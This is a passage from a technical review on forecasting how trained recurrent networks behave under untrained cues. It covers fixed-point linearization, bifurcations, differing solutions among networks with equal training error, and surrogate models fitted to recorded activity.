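1 − tanh²(2(1 − c))

At c = 1 the gain is 1, and at c = 0 it is only 0.071, because the unit is nearly saturated.

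| Cue c | Gain by interpolation | Gain by recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.303 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.420 |
| 0.75 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the half cue, interpolation overstates the gain by about a quarter, but the error could be hard to detect from the network's choices. If a second input passes through a mirror-image unit with gain 1 − tanh²(2c), the two inputs have equal gains at c = 0.5 under either forecast, so the stronger input should determine the choice in both cases.

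An uneven cue with conflicting inputs is a better test. Suppose c is 0.25 and the two inputs are 0.3 and −0.1, which are small enough for the linear formula to apply. Interpolation gives 0.3 × 0.303 − 0.1 × 0.768 = 0.014, which predicts a choice in favour of the first input. Recomputation gives 0.3 × 0.181 − 0.1 × 0.786 = −0.024, which predicts the opposite choice.

The choice of state variable makes a large difference to interpolation, as it did with the flip-flop pulses. The unit's activity rests at 0.964 when c is 0 and at 0 when c is 1. Averaging these two activities and taking the slope at the midpoint gives a gain of 0.768, which is further off than before. Averaging the total inputs instead gives exactly 0.42.

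Averaging whole recurrent Jacobians can also make a network's memory look worse than it is. Suppose that each context has one perfectly neutral mode and that all other modes decay with a time constant of 1. If both neutral modes point the same way, the averaged Jacobian has a neutral mode too. But if they differ slightly, so that a unit displacement along either context's line has a projection of only 0.9 onto the other context's selection vector, the slowest mode of the average has a time constant of only 20. Interpolation would then predict rapid forgetting, even if the network actually has an intact line attractor under the half cue.

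For a brain, it isn't clear which quantity to average. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys and found two mechanisms that matched them equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with context, while the other relied on subtle changes in the inputs. Interpolating between contexts would therefore mean averaging recurrent Jacobians in the first model and inputs in the second.

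Recomputing avoids these choices and, when the network's weights are known, takes little more computation than the original search. It would be natural to use interpolation as a rough guess for cues close to a trained one, and to recompute otherwise.

### Fixed points that exist only between the trained cues

A more serious problem for interpolation is that fixed points can appear, vanish or change stability as the cue moves from one trained value to another. Such a change is a bifurcation, which *A ghost mechanism* (2025) defines as a shift in behaviour that alters the number or stability of fixed points, periodic orbits or other invariant sets.

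A single unit that excites itself is enough to show this:

x → tanh(2x + 2c − 1)

It has a single fixed point at −0.995 when c = 0 and at 0.995 when c = 1. Both are attractors with an eigenvalue of 0.02. Interpolating between the two therefore predicts that at c = 0.5 there is a single attractor at 0, to which the state returns almost at once after any disturbance.

The unit actually has three fixed points at c = 0.5. The one at 0 has an eigenvalue of 2, so it repels. The other two, at −0.957 and 0.957, are attractors. The unit can therefore store one bit under the half cue, which it cannot do under either trained cue.

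The extra fixed points exist only while c is between 0.234 and 0.766. If c rises slowly from 0, the state stays negative until c passes 0.766, then jumps to a positive value. If c falls slowly from 1, the state stays positive until c drops below 0.234. The response to a half cue therefore depends on the preceding cue. The accounts for the two trained cues do not show this. Recomputing the fixed points for the half cue reveals both attractors, but predicting the response also requires knowing the network's starting state.

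A bifurcation can also be hard to notice within a trial. Sussillo and Barak analysed a two-variable system in which a parameter a plays a role like that of the cue:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is slightly negative, the system has an attractor and a saddle close together. They merge at a = 0, and for positive a there is no fixed point. But the state still slows down where they used to be, at a slow point that Sussillo and Barak call a ghost. Passing it takes roughly 2π/√a units of time, which is about 63 for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. In a trial lasting 50 units, the network could behave much as if the attractor still existed.

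Sensory inputs can cause bifurcations too. The decision network that Marraffa and colleagues analysed has a stable fixed point near its starting state when the sensory inputs are off. With a steady relevant input, it instead has the unstable fixed point that separates the two choices. They conclude that the average input acts as a parameter that reshapes the dynamics, and offer this as an alternative to the line-attractor explanation.

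The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, at least for forecasting. A one-millisecond pulse ends before the state relaxes, so the fixed points found without sensory input determine most of the response. A steady input is still present as the state relaxes, so a fixed-point search under a mixed cue should also include the average sensory input. Marraffa and colleagues also found that the slow curve along which the decision unfolds keeps much the same shape across contexts and inputs. This gives some hope for interpolating the curve's shape, though not the fixed points on it. However, they again tested only the two trained contexts.

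### Fifty-one cues for a sine wave

A network trained on many cues shows more clearly how fixed points depend on the cue. Sussillo and Barak's 200-unit sine-wave generator was trained on 51 steady inputs, spaced about 0.02 apart, with target frequencies from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time in steps of 0.01.

Every cue had a fixed point in the middle of its oscillation, with two unstable modes whose eigenvalues form a complex pair, a ± ib. In continuous time, a small displacement from the point grows as e^(at) and rotates at b radians per unit of time. The values of b are the frequencies that closely matched their targets. One cycle should take 2π/b, or about 63 units of time at the slowest frequency and 10.5 at the fastest.

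These were all trained cues, and the search started from states taken from the network's oscillations under those same cues. The result shows that a local calculation can recover how fast the network oscillates under a familiar cue, but not that it can predict this for an unseen one.

Testing a cue halfway between two trained values would add little. If the neighbouring frequencies are 0.20 and 0.21, simple interpolation gives about 0.205 without any analysis of the network. Leaving a wide band of cues out of training, or testing beyond the trained range, would be more informative. One would solve for the fixed point at the new input, linearize there, and record the frequency predicted by the imaginary part, b, before running the network. The real part, a, gives a second prediction. If it becomes negative, small oscillations around the point should die out, which could not be predicted from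 a curve fitted to the trained frequencies.

There is some evidence that the number of fixed points changes with the input. Sussillo and Barak found a second fixed point outside the trajectory for the four slowest oscillations, but only one fixed point for each of the other 47. If their search missed none, there is a bifurcation between the fourth and fifth cues. It has no obvious effect on the output, presumably because the oscillation stays away from the extra point. A change in the number of fixed points therefore matters for a forecast only if it happens near the states the network visits.

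### Fixed points at interpolated rules

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, did search for fixed points at untrained cues. They trained networks on up to 15 tasks, most of which involve seeing a direction and later reporting it, reversing it or comparing it with another. Each task has its own rule input, which is 1 during that task and 0 otherwise. To move between two sets of inputs u₁ and u₂, they used

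(1 − α)·u₁ + α·u₂

and repeated the search as α rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

The networks never received a steady half-and-half rule in training. However, every input carried noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a rule input could come close to 0.5 for a single step.

In a network trained on one task, the interpolation ran from the memory period of a trial to the response period. During the memory period, the network stored a direction on a ring of fixed points that did not affect the output. When the fixation input changed from 1 to 0, the ring rotated so that it did affect the output. An approximate ring existed at every intermediate value of the fixation input, so the network seems to use the same ring for both memory and response.

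Another network learned two tasks. After a delay, it had to report the remembered direction in MemoryPro and the opposite direction in MemoryAnti. While the stimulus was on, each mixture of the two rules produced two attractors with an unstable fixed point between them. This point moved smoothly as the mixture changed, and the network's state ended up at a different attractor for each task.

This arrangement suggests that the response should switch abruptly, even though the fixed points move gradually. The switch should occur at the mixture where the boundary between the attractors passes the network's state. Averaging the outputs for the two rules would instead give zero at the half cue, because the two correct answers are opposite. Driscoll and colleagues ran the network at intermediate rules to identify the relevant fixed points, but did not test a forecast of the response.

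Driscoll and colleagues compared pairs of rules in a network trained on all 15 tasks. Between the rules for two tasks that required categorizing directions by which half of the circle they fell in, the relevant unstable fixed point moved smoothly and stayed unstable. Between the rules for DelayAnti (report the opposite direction after a delay) and ReactPro (report the same direction at once), the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location and changed stability. They interpret the jump as a bifurcation.

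The jump may have occurred without any fixed point appearing or vanishing. The network can have hundreds of fixed points, and the analysis followed whichever was closest to the state at the end of the period. The closest point can change simply because the state has moved closer to another one. Following each point separately in very small steps of α would settle this.

Driscoll and colleagues also caution that a bifurcation on the straight path between two rules does not rule out a smooth path elsewhere. For example, if a second cue reduced the self-exciting unit's self-excitation from 2 to below 1 halfway through, the unit would have a single fixed point throughout, and that point would move smoothly from −0.995 to 0.995. For forecasting, though, only the fixed points at the mixture presented matter, regardless of the path taken to reach it.

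### Learning a new task through its cue

In the same study, Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether networks reuse their fixed points in new tasks. They trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input. This input adds a constant to each unit, so it can reposition the existing dynamics but cannot change the connections between units. The networks learned MemoryAnti this way.

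Networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly after training on just two other tasks: DelayAnti, which requires reversing a direction, and MemoryPro, which requires remembering one. In these networks, interpolating between the old and new rules showed that MemoryAnti reused fixed points from both tasks. Networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro, neither of which involves reversal, learned more slowly and less reliably. They reused the memory ring but developed a new fixed point for the reversal.

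Mixing two trained cues varies the input only along a line, while a new rule input for a 256-unit network has 256 adjustable numbers and can bring the network to fixed points that no mixture of two trained cues would produce. *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* also reports that networks can learn unseen tasks through their input weights alone, with the recurrent dynamics held constant.

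This is good evidence that networks reuse parts of their dynamics. The account predicted which earlier tasks would help, but it didn't predict the response to an unseen cue, because training fitted the cue to the new task. Across the task set, Driscoll and colleagues used the similarity of unit activity between tasks to estimate which held-out tasks needed new dynamics. Two matching tasks with unusual activity were harder to learn through the cue alone than by training all the weights. ReactAnti also had unusual activity, but networks learned it easily either way, so the measure is only a rough guide.

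Lesions provide more direct support for the fixed-point account. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced a group of units associated with delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks that needed delayed responses. In the memory tasks, the lesion hardly changed the fixed points during the stimulus but kept the ring from rotating towards the readout during the response, which is where the account would place the damage.

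A stricter test would use a new rule input without training it. Driscoll and colleagues note that earlier networks could perform some new tasks when given a linear combination of other tasks' rule inputs, and that this has not yet been explained. For MemoryAnti, one could try the rule inputs for MemoryPro plus DelayAnti minus DelayPro. Solving for the fixed points under this combination would show in advance whether the network should both remember the direction and reverse it, or fail at one of the two.

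Some mixtures should be easy to forecast because the cues hardly differ. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. For four of the tasks, the weights on the rule inputs were highly correlated and the cue became largely redundant, so mixing those four cues should change the networks' responses little. The fifth task presents its options in sequence, and its cue remained essential, so mixing that cue with one of the others would be a more revealing test.

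Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks without a task cue to accumulate noisy evidence and report all their classifications at once. Their test outside the training distribution measures whether a linear decoder can recover the quantities behind the evidence, not whether the network can handle an unseen combination of cues. But the design suggests another way to answer mixed questions. The networks store estimates of both quantities on a two-dimensional attractor, so a new readout could weigh the two in any proportion. The network of Mante and colleagues accumulates only the relevant input, so a new readout could not recover the total for the other input.

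## Networks that agree on training inputs and differ elsewhere

Each forecast so far was computed from the weights of the network it describes. Networks trained on the same task may need separate forecasts, even though they produce nearly the same outputs during training. Their outputs are scored only on certain inputs and at certain times, and very different mechanisms can achieve the same score.

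### Two neurons and one target

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, began with a network small enough to map almost completely. It has two neurons and no input, and its state follows

dx/dt = −x + W·tanh(x)

where W contains four weights. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time T = 10. Training ignores where it is at any other time.

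Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks from random initial weights and found several kinds of solution, which they illustrate with three networks that all meet the target. In one, the state settles at a stable fixed point near the target. In another, it follows a limit cycle, a closed path that it repeats forever. In the third, the state passes through the target and then slowly decays to zero.

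A linear version, without the tanh, shows how this can happen. Each neuron excites itself with strength p, the first excites the second with strength r, and the second inhibits the first with strength q. The state then rotates while it grows or shrinks at the rate g = p − 1. One way to match the target exactly is to choose r and q so that √(qr) = π/20 and √(r/q) = e^(−10g), which is possible for any g.

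| Growth rate g | Second neuron at t = 5 | At t = 10 (scored) | At t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1 | 54.6 |

All three networks have zero training error. The weights can change smoothly from one row to the next without increasing this error, even though the origin changes from an attractor to a repeller. (With the tanh restored, saturation would stop the growth in the last row.) Turner and colleagues found this kind of bifurcation along a continuous family of solutions in their tanh network.

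Other solutions lay in disconnected regions of weight space. A simple example is a linear network that has to reach the target in two discrete steps. If the weight matrix W does this, so does −W, because the two minus signs cancel. After three steps, however, the two networks are in opposite states.

Linearization can distinguish many of these solutions without running the networks past T = 10. The origin is a fixed point for every W, and the Jacobian there is W minus the identity matrix. Turner and colleagues used its eigenvalues to map which weights make the origin stable. So we can still forecast how networks with equal training error will behave, but each forecast has to come from that network's own weights.

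Larger networks have even more freedom. The recall task that Qian and Pehlevan used to compare slow modes with chains amounts to one equation, which sets the gain from input to output at the end of the delay to 1. A network of 20 units can adjust 440 weights to satisfy it.

### Timing and memory in 400 networks per task

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 ordinary networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks. Training stopped once the mean squared error reached 10⁻⁴.

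| Task | What the network must do | Trained range |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was larger | Sizes 2 to 10, delays 5 to 24 steps |
| Interval discrimination | Report which of two intervals was longer | Intervals of 10 to 30 steps |
| Interval reproduction | Wait as long after a "Set" pulse as the gap between "Ready" and "Set", then emit a "Go" pulse | Gaps of 20 to 50 steps |

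To test the networks outside these ranges, they increased the pulse sizes, delays and intervals.

In delayed discrimination, one network stored the size of the first pulse at a slow point and another stored it on a limit cycle, with a different point or cycle for each size. Because the delays varied, the second pulse reached the cycling network at many phases of its cycle, yet the network answered correctly throughout the trained range. Its output oscillated only with larger pulses and longer delays. These mechanisms suggest that at long delays, a network with slow points should gradually lose the stored value, while a cycling network's errors may come and go as the delay increases.

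The problem is clearer in interval reproduction. One network followed a nearly circular path after Ready, and Set moved its state to a different region, where it timed the second interval. Another used a single path for both intervals, and Set moved the state to a different point on it. Because that path ended in a Go pulse, the second network emitted Go before Set arrived when the gap between Ready and Set was much longer than in training.

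Some networks also emitted a second Go pulse if Set came after the first Go pulse. In training, Set always came before Go, so the task didn't determine how networks should respond to a late Set pulse. Turner and colleagues point out that one couldn't have predicted the second Go pulse from plots of the networks' main activity patterns on training trials.

### Why fixed points were not enough

Earlier studies had described networks mainly by their fixed points. Turner and colleagues needed a different description because their tasks depend mostly on transient activity. While a network is timing an interval, its state has to keep changing. The fixed points may show where the state will end up, but not how long it takes to get there or what the network outputs on the way.

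The late Set pulse shows why the Jacobians may not solve this problem. If the network has returned to rest at a stable fixed point, the input Jacobian there gives the direction and approximate size of the first push from Set. But the network must move far from the fixed point to produce a second Go pulse, and we can conclude from the linear system at that point only that small disturbances die out.

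Turner and colleagues instead reduced each network to a graph. They ran the network without input, applied the task's pulses at suitable moments, and followed each path until it repeated itself or nearly stopped. They merged two paths when the distance between them became small compared with the distance the state moves in one step. They then removed nodes that added no information about the outputs or the responses to inputs. Each remaining node represents a region of states with the same output and the same possible futures, and the arrows represent transitions caused by an input or by the network's own dynamics.

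The 400 networks trained on interval reproduction had only a few different graphs, and four of these covered 93% of the networks. Four graphs also covered 88% of the interval discrimination networks, but the delayed discrimination networks were more varied, with eight graphs covering 69%. The graphs also depended on architecture, as the most common one among GRUs trained on interval reproduction did not occur in any of the 400 ordinary networks.

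These graphs describe behaviour outside training well, partly because they are built from that behaviour. The method runs the network far beyond the length of a trial, then compresses the result. An arrow from "after Go" back to "Go" therefore records a second response that occurred in the simulation. The compression discards the time between states, so a graph can show that a network will respond again but not when.

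In a separate test that came closer to a forecast, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a network's graph from its activity on training trials alone, using features such as the curvature and speed of each path. It did better than chance on networks it hadn't been trained on. For interval reproduction, it often confused the two most common graphs. Networks with these graphs behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only after Go, so one would expect a method based on training activity to fail here.

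### The study that found the same fixed points everywhere

Two years earlier, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They compared thousands of networks with different architectures and found that the geometry of the activity varied greatly between architectures, but the layout of the fixed points, the transitions between them and the linearized dynamics around them were often the same.

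Turner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs. They suggest that the tasks matter because those in the universality study require an informative output at every step, while theirs require one only at the end of a trial. A network that has to report a running total at every step must always keep the total available to its readout, but one that reports only at the end can store the information in any form until then.

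Turner and colleagues checked this partly by training networks on context-dependent integration, one of the tasks from the universality study. All the networks formed an approximate line attractor. They then gave the networks five input patterns that each summed to zero, so the correct final output was zero. The errors varied considerably in size but not in kind, even among networks with very low training error.

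These errors correlated only weakly with five measurements of each network's linearized dynamics, including the length of the selection vector and the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. This is a weak test of linearized forecasts, partly because the five measurements left out the largest eigenvalue, which should matter a great deal here. For example, an integrator that receives +1 for ten steps and −1 for the next ten ends at −0.91 if its eigenvalue is 0.99 and at −0.10 if its eigenvalue is 0.999. A fairer test would use all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors in the forecasting formula and compare its output with the network's, instead of correlating the error with one measurement at a time.

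The two studies are compatible because networks with the same arrangement of fixed points can make the same type of error on an unfamiliar input, but to very different degrees.

How often training specifies the output seems to matter, and so does how precisely it does so. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four frequency bands. A short pulse indicated the band, and the network then had to oscillate in that band for several seconds. The training score covered almost the whole period but measured only the share of the output's power within the band. Networks oscillating at 15 Hz and 28 Hz could therefore both score perfectly in the 14–29 Hz band.

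Yamaguti and Nakamura found that the networks combined three ways of switching between frequency bands. Different neurons could take over the oscillation, a shift in average activity could move the network near a different unstable fixed point, or the neurons could change their relative timing so that some frequencies cancelled in the averaged output. Networks from different training runs could use different mechanisms for the same pair of bands. When the relative timing changes, the output frequency can change while individual neurons keep oscillating as before, so a forecast of one neuron's rhythm may not match the network's output.

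### Networks trained to be dissimilar

In their 2025 study of alternative solutions, Qian and Pehlevan provide good evidence that networks don't need attractors to solve tasks that score a precise output at every step. Ordinary training may favour attractors, so they trained networks to solve the same tasks in a different way.

Researchers trained a reference network on a task, then trained a second network with a penalty that increased with how accurately a linear function of its activity could predict the reference network's activity. They trained a third network with the same kind of penalty for predicting the activity of both earlier networks. The penalty excluded the activity that drives the output, because networks that produce the same correct output must share it.

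The penalty measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's activity. A new network that copied the reference solution and added a lot of irrelevant activity would still predict the reference perfectly, so it would be penalized. If the penalty had measured prediction in the opposite direction, this network would have received only a small penalty despite using the same mechanism, because the reference would predict only a small part of its total activity.

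The new networks did not store information in attractors on any of the three tasks that Qian and Pehlevan tried. On context-dependent integration, they used oscillations instead of line attractors. On the 3-bit flip-flop, the first alternative had no stable fixed points at the eight memory states, and the second had an unstable fixed point near each one. On the third task, remembering an angle, ordinary networks stored the angle on a ring of fixed points, whereas the first alternative stored it in rotating activity, so the direction encoding the angle kept changing.

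The flip-flop and integration tasks both require the correct output at every step. Turner and colleagues' suggestion may therefore explain why ordinary training finds similar solutions to such tasks, but attractors are not the only mechanism that works. Networks that used other mechanisms made slight but noticeable errors in their flip-flop outputs, and ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions.

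To find out whether the new mechanisms made a practical difference, Qian and Pehlevan tested all the networks under harder conditions:

| Task | Harder conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | More input noise, longer trials | The second alternative did moderately better in heavy noise and coped well with longer trials |
| 3-bit flip-flop | More input noise, longer trials | Most networks performed almost identically, but the second alternative did moderately better in heavy noise |
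| Angle memory | More input noise, greater memory load | The first alternative did clearly better when both were high and clearly worse at low memory loads |

The second alternative never beat the ordinary networks on angle memory, and Qian and Pehlevan suspect it hadn't learned the task as well.

On the flip-flop task, networks with and without stable memories performed almost the same in most conditions. A researcher could not have told from these scores alone which mechanism a network used. A forecast of good performance on longer trials would have been correct for nearly all of the networks, so its success would be little evidence of whether a network had attractors.

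Lengthening a flip-flop trial is also a weak test of memory. In this version, each channel has a 10% chance of a pulse at every step. If that rate stays the same, a longer trial contains more pulses, but the average gap between them doesn't change. Any given gap has about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 50 steps, regardless of the trial's length. Withholding pulses for several hundred steps would test memory much harder.

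The angle-memory test has a different problem in that it does not isolate memory. Qian and Pehlevan define memory load as the fraction of the combined stimulus and memory time during which the stimulus is off, and they keep the combined time fixed. A greater load therefore means both a longer delay and a shorter exposure to a noisy stimulus. The first alternative may have performed better because it retained the angle better or because it estimated the angle better to begin with.

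Each alternative was a single network, compared with 40 ordinary ones. The results show that a different mechanism can lead to different behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, but not that oscillating networks in general tolerate noise better.

### What happens after the trial ends

On some tasks, ordinary training produces more than one mechanism, without the special penalty needed to create the dissimilar networks. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* examines this in about 80,000 networks. In its simplest task, a network must output 0 during a delay and then 1 during a short response period, after which the trial ends.

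The paper analyses two one-parameter models of this task. In the first, the state passes a slow point:

dx/dt = x² + r

In the first network, x starts at zero and grows without limit as time approaches π/(2√r), when the output switches from 0 to 1. In the second, the state moves around a circle and the output depends on the sign of sin(2πrt), which first turns negative at time 1/(2r).

Suppose the delay lasts 75 units of time and the response period 10. Both models solve the task exactly, the first with r = 0.00044 and the second with r = 0.0067. The trial ends at t = 85, and their outputs are identical until t = 150. The circling model's output then switches back to 0 and returns to 1 at t = 225 without any new input, while the other model's output stays at 1.

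Linearization would reveal the difference. An unstable fixed point lies at the centre of the circle, and its modes rotate once every 150 units of time, which correctly predicts the second response. The first model has a slow point but no fixed points, so its linearization gives no reason to expect a repeat.

The paper reports the same contrast in trained networks. A 100-neuron network, with recurrent weights restricted so that its activity depends on only two underlying variables, was trained on a delay of 75 ms. It learned a limit cycle with a learning rate of 0.01 and slow points with a rate of 0.0001, but failed to learn with a rate of 1. Both solutions produced a similar sequence of active neurons during the trial. Afterwards, the network with the limit cycle repeated the sequence, while the one with slow points settled into steady activity.

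If the learning rate is too high, a training step can move either model's parameter into a region where small changes no longer affect the error, and learning stops. The largest usable learning rate falls as the delay gets longer, and it falls faster for slow points than for limit cycles. When networks without the restriction on their weights were trained to report which of two cues they had received, doubling the delay reduced this rate by a factor of about 17 for slow points and about 7 for limit cycles. Longer delays therefore favour limit cycles at a fixed learning rate. The mechanism can also change during training, as in one network that first solved the simple task with slow points and later developed a limit cycle.

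A small change to the task had an even larger effect. When the network also had to return its output to 0 for 30 ms after responding, most of the restricted networks learned limit cycles. When the required period of zero output was 50 ms on the two-cue task, the unrestricted networks no longer learned slow-point solutions. This fits the suggestion that periods without a required output allow more than one mechanism, because requiring an output during one such period eliminated one of the two solutions.

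The paper's main measurement outside training is whether activity keeps oscillating after the trial. This distinguishes the mechanisms well, but it doesn't show how either type of network would handle a longer delay or a distracting pulse.

### Similar dynamics and different errors

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured errors on longer delays and trials. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine-wave generation and path integration, in which a network tracks a position from speed and direction. In each condition, they trained 50 networks to the same error threshold and compared them in three ways.

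They compared the recurrent weights of two networks after matching their units as closely as possible. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear next-step model to each network's activity on training trials, then measured how much two models differed after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. To compare behaviour outside training, they doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the trial length in the other tasks, then calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

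| Change in training | Differences in weights | Differences in dynamics | Spread of errors outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Larger | Smaller | Smaller |
| More feature learning | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| More units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Feature learning here means how much training changes a network's internal responses, rather than using the random ones it started with. More feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on familiar trials but their errors more varied on unfamiliar ones. Networks with similar dynamics in training therefore may not behave similarly elsewhere. Huang and colleagues suggest overfitting as a cause, since the average error outside training also rose on three of the four tasks.

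Making the task more demanding had a more consistent effect. In one experiment, networks doing delayed discrimination also had to report the size of the difference between the two pulses. Their dynamics became more alike, their errors at doubled delays varied less, and they developed additional line attractors. Requiring this extra output narrowed the range of solutions, as requiring silence did in the other study.

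The spread of errors doesn't fully measure how differently networks behave, because networks with the same error can give opposite responses. If one network always classifies the first pulse as larger and another always classifies the second as larger, both are wrong on half of a balanced set of trials. Doubling the length of a flip-flop trial is also an easy test, because with a 30% chance of a pulse per step, a channel almost never goes more than 20 steps without a new one.

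Another possible reason why similar dynamics do not guarantee similar errors is that the linear models can omit directions of activity that affect the output. Huang and colleagues fitted theirs using only the directions that together explained 99% of the variance in activity. When Qian and Pehlevan optimized a recall network to use little activity, the directions with the most activity were different from those in which a disturbance during the delay most affected the output. Two such networks could look alike in their main activity and still respond differently to a disturbance in a direction that hardly contributes to it.

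For these linear networks, the weights give an exact forecast of the effect of noise. Let q(t) be the list of effects on the output, a time t later, of a unit disturbance to each neuron. If independent white noise of strength σ enters every neuron during a delay of length τ, the variance it adds to the output is

σ² · ∫ ‖q(t)‖² dt, taken from t = 0 to t = τ

Two networks can recall the pulse equally well without noise but have very different values of this integral. Comparing the integrals shows which network will be less reliable under noise, without having to simulate it. In the trained nonlinear networks that Huang and colleagues compared, the low-activity directions may matter less, because ordinary training tends to favour slow modes in which activity and influence lie along similar directions. Their comparison of dynamics cannot test this because it first discards the low-activity directions.

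## Models fitted to a network's activity

Computing Jacobians requires a network's weights, which researchers don't have for a brain or for a commercial model they can access only through its inputs and outputs. They can still record activity and use it to estimate a simpler model, called a fitted surrogate. The surrogate's forecasts can be very accurate, but they depend on which states the researchers recorded as well as on the network.

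### A linear model from regression

The simplest surrogate has the same form as the linear forecast at a fixed point:

s(t) ≈ A·s(t−1) + B·x(t)

A linear model can approximate the network's recorded state s(t) as A·s(t−1) + B·x(t), where x(t) is the input. In a linearized account, A and B are the recurrent and input Jacobians. To fit them instead, the researcher runs the network on many inputs and records each state with the previous state and the input that arrived between them. Least squares finds the A and B that minimize the sum of ‖s(t) − A·s(t−1) − B·x(t)‖² over these records. The fitted model can start from any state and run on any input sequence, using its own predictions as the previous states.

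Regression averages over the recorded states, whereas a Jacobian is exact at one point. Suppose a unit responds to an input u with tanh(u), and all the training inputs are +1 or −1. The tangent at zero has a slope of 1, so it predicts a response of 1 to an input of 1, but the true response is 0.76. Regression gives a slope of 0.76 and predicts the training responses exactly. For a new input of 0.2, the true response is 0.197, while the tangent predicts 0.200 and the regression predicts 0.152. The fitted slope also depends on the training inputs. For the same unit, training inputs of +2 and −2 would give a slope of 0.48.

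### Linear dynamics in transformed coordinates

A nonlinear system can be exactly linear in other coordinates. For example, suppose two variables update as a → 0.9a and b → 0.5b + a². Because of the a² term, no linear model in a and b is exact. But if we also track c = a², then c → 0.81c and b → 0.5b + c, so all three updates are linear.

The Koopman operator generalizes this idea. It acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself, and turns a function φ into the function that gives φ's value one step later:

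(Kφ)(s) = φ(F(s))

This operation is linear even when F is not, but it usually requires infinitely many functions. Researchers therefore choose a finite list of functions and fit A and B by regression as before, using the functions' values in place of the state.

Inputs complicate this. If an input u is added to a in the example, the update for c becomes c → 0.81c + 1.8·a·u + u², and the product a·u does not fit the form A·s + B·x. Explaining how "not" changes the effect of the next word in the sentiment network required a similar product term.

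If the list is finite, its functions are continuous and it includes the state itself, the linear model also cannot be exact in both basins of a network with two memories. An exact model would make the final state vary continuously with the starting state, but the network's final state jumps at the boundary between the basins.

In *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang applied this approach to a two-layer LSTM that forecasts a building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from the previous 96. They used the state itself as the list of functions, so their Koopman model is the ordinary regression above, fitted separately to each layer. The model has 512 state variables because each of the 256 units carries two numbers.

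Termehchi and colleagues used A and B to derive an upper limit on how much a disturbance to the inputs can increase the LSTM's error. When they added disturbances of up to 2.55 kW to the test data, the LSTM's typical error rose by 0.05 to 2.7 kW, and never by more than the limit. This is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate, because a loose limit can hold even if the surrogate is poor. They do not report how well the surrogate forecasts the LSTM's states or outputs. They also fitted it to states from the test period they later disturbed, so the inputs were not entirely held out.

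Their other result is better evidence. They used the surrogate to design a feedback signal that counteracts disturbances, and added it to the LSTM without retraining. This reduced mean squared error by 75% for disturbances of fixed size and by 59% for disturbances of random size. The surrogate therefore captured something useful about how disturbances change the LSTM's state, although they compared the feedback signal only with having no feedback.

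### Models with more than one linear rule

A switching linear model has several pairs of matrices A and B and a rule for choosing between them. One way to fit it is to assign each time step to the pair that predicts it best, refit each pair by regression, and repeat. The matrices in Smith and colleagues' Jacobian switching system also change from step to step, but they are computed from a network's weights.

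A piecewise-linear recurrent network combines the rule and the matrices in one equation. A version with 100 hidden units is

z(t) = A·z(t−1) + W₁·[φ(W₂·z(t−1) + h₂) − φ(W₂·z(t−1))] + h₁

where φ replaces negative values with zero. As in the piecewise-linear networks described earlier, the update is linear within each region. Researchers train the model on short sequences and reset its state to the data every few steps, which keeps early errors from growing.

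| Model | What it takes in | What it estimates | What it can forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with inputs | States and inputs | One A and one B | Responses around a single resting state |
| Koopman | States, inputs and a list of functions | A and B for the function values | Curved dynamics, usually within one basin |
| Switching linear | States, inputs and a number of regimes | An A and B for each regime, and a switching rule | Several memories, and the kinds of transition in the data |
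| Piecewise-linear network | Sequences of states or outputs | All the weights of the equation | Several memories, cycles or chaos, if the data cover them |

### Data from only one basin

An example shows why the last condition in the table matters. A state x has velocity x − x³ when x is positive and x − k·x³ when x is negative. The true system has k = 1 and attractors at 1 and −1. With k = 0.01 the left attractor is at −10, and with k = 0 there is no left attractor, so a state that starts negative decreases without bound. These systems are identical for positive x, so a surrogate fitted only there could have any k and still predict every recorded trajectory perfectly, however much data it was fitted to.

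Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. If a system has several attractors and the class of models is flexible enough, infinitely many models in the class have no error in the training basins but substantial error elsewhere.

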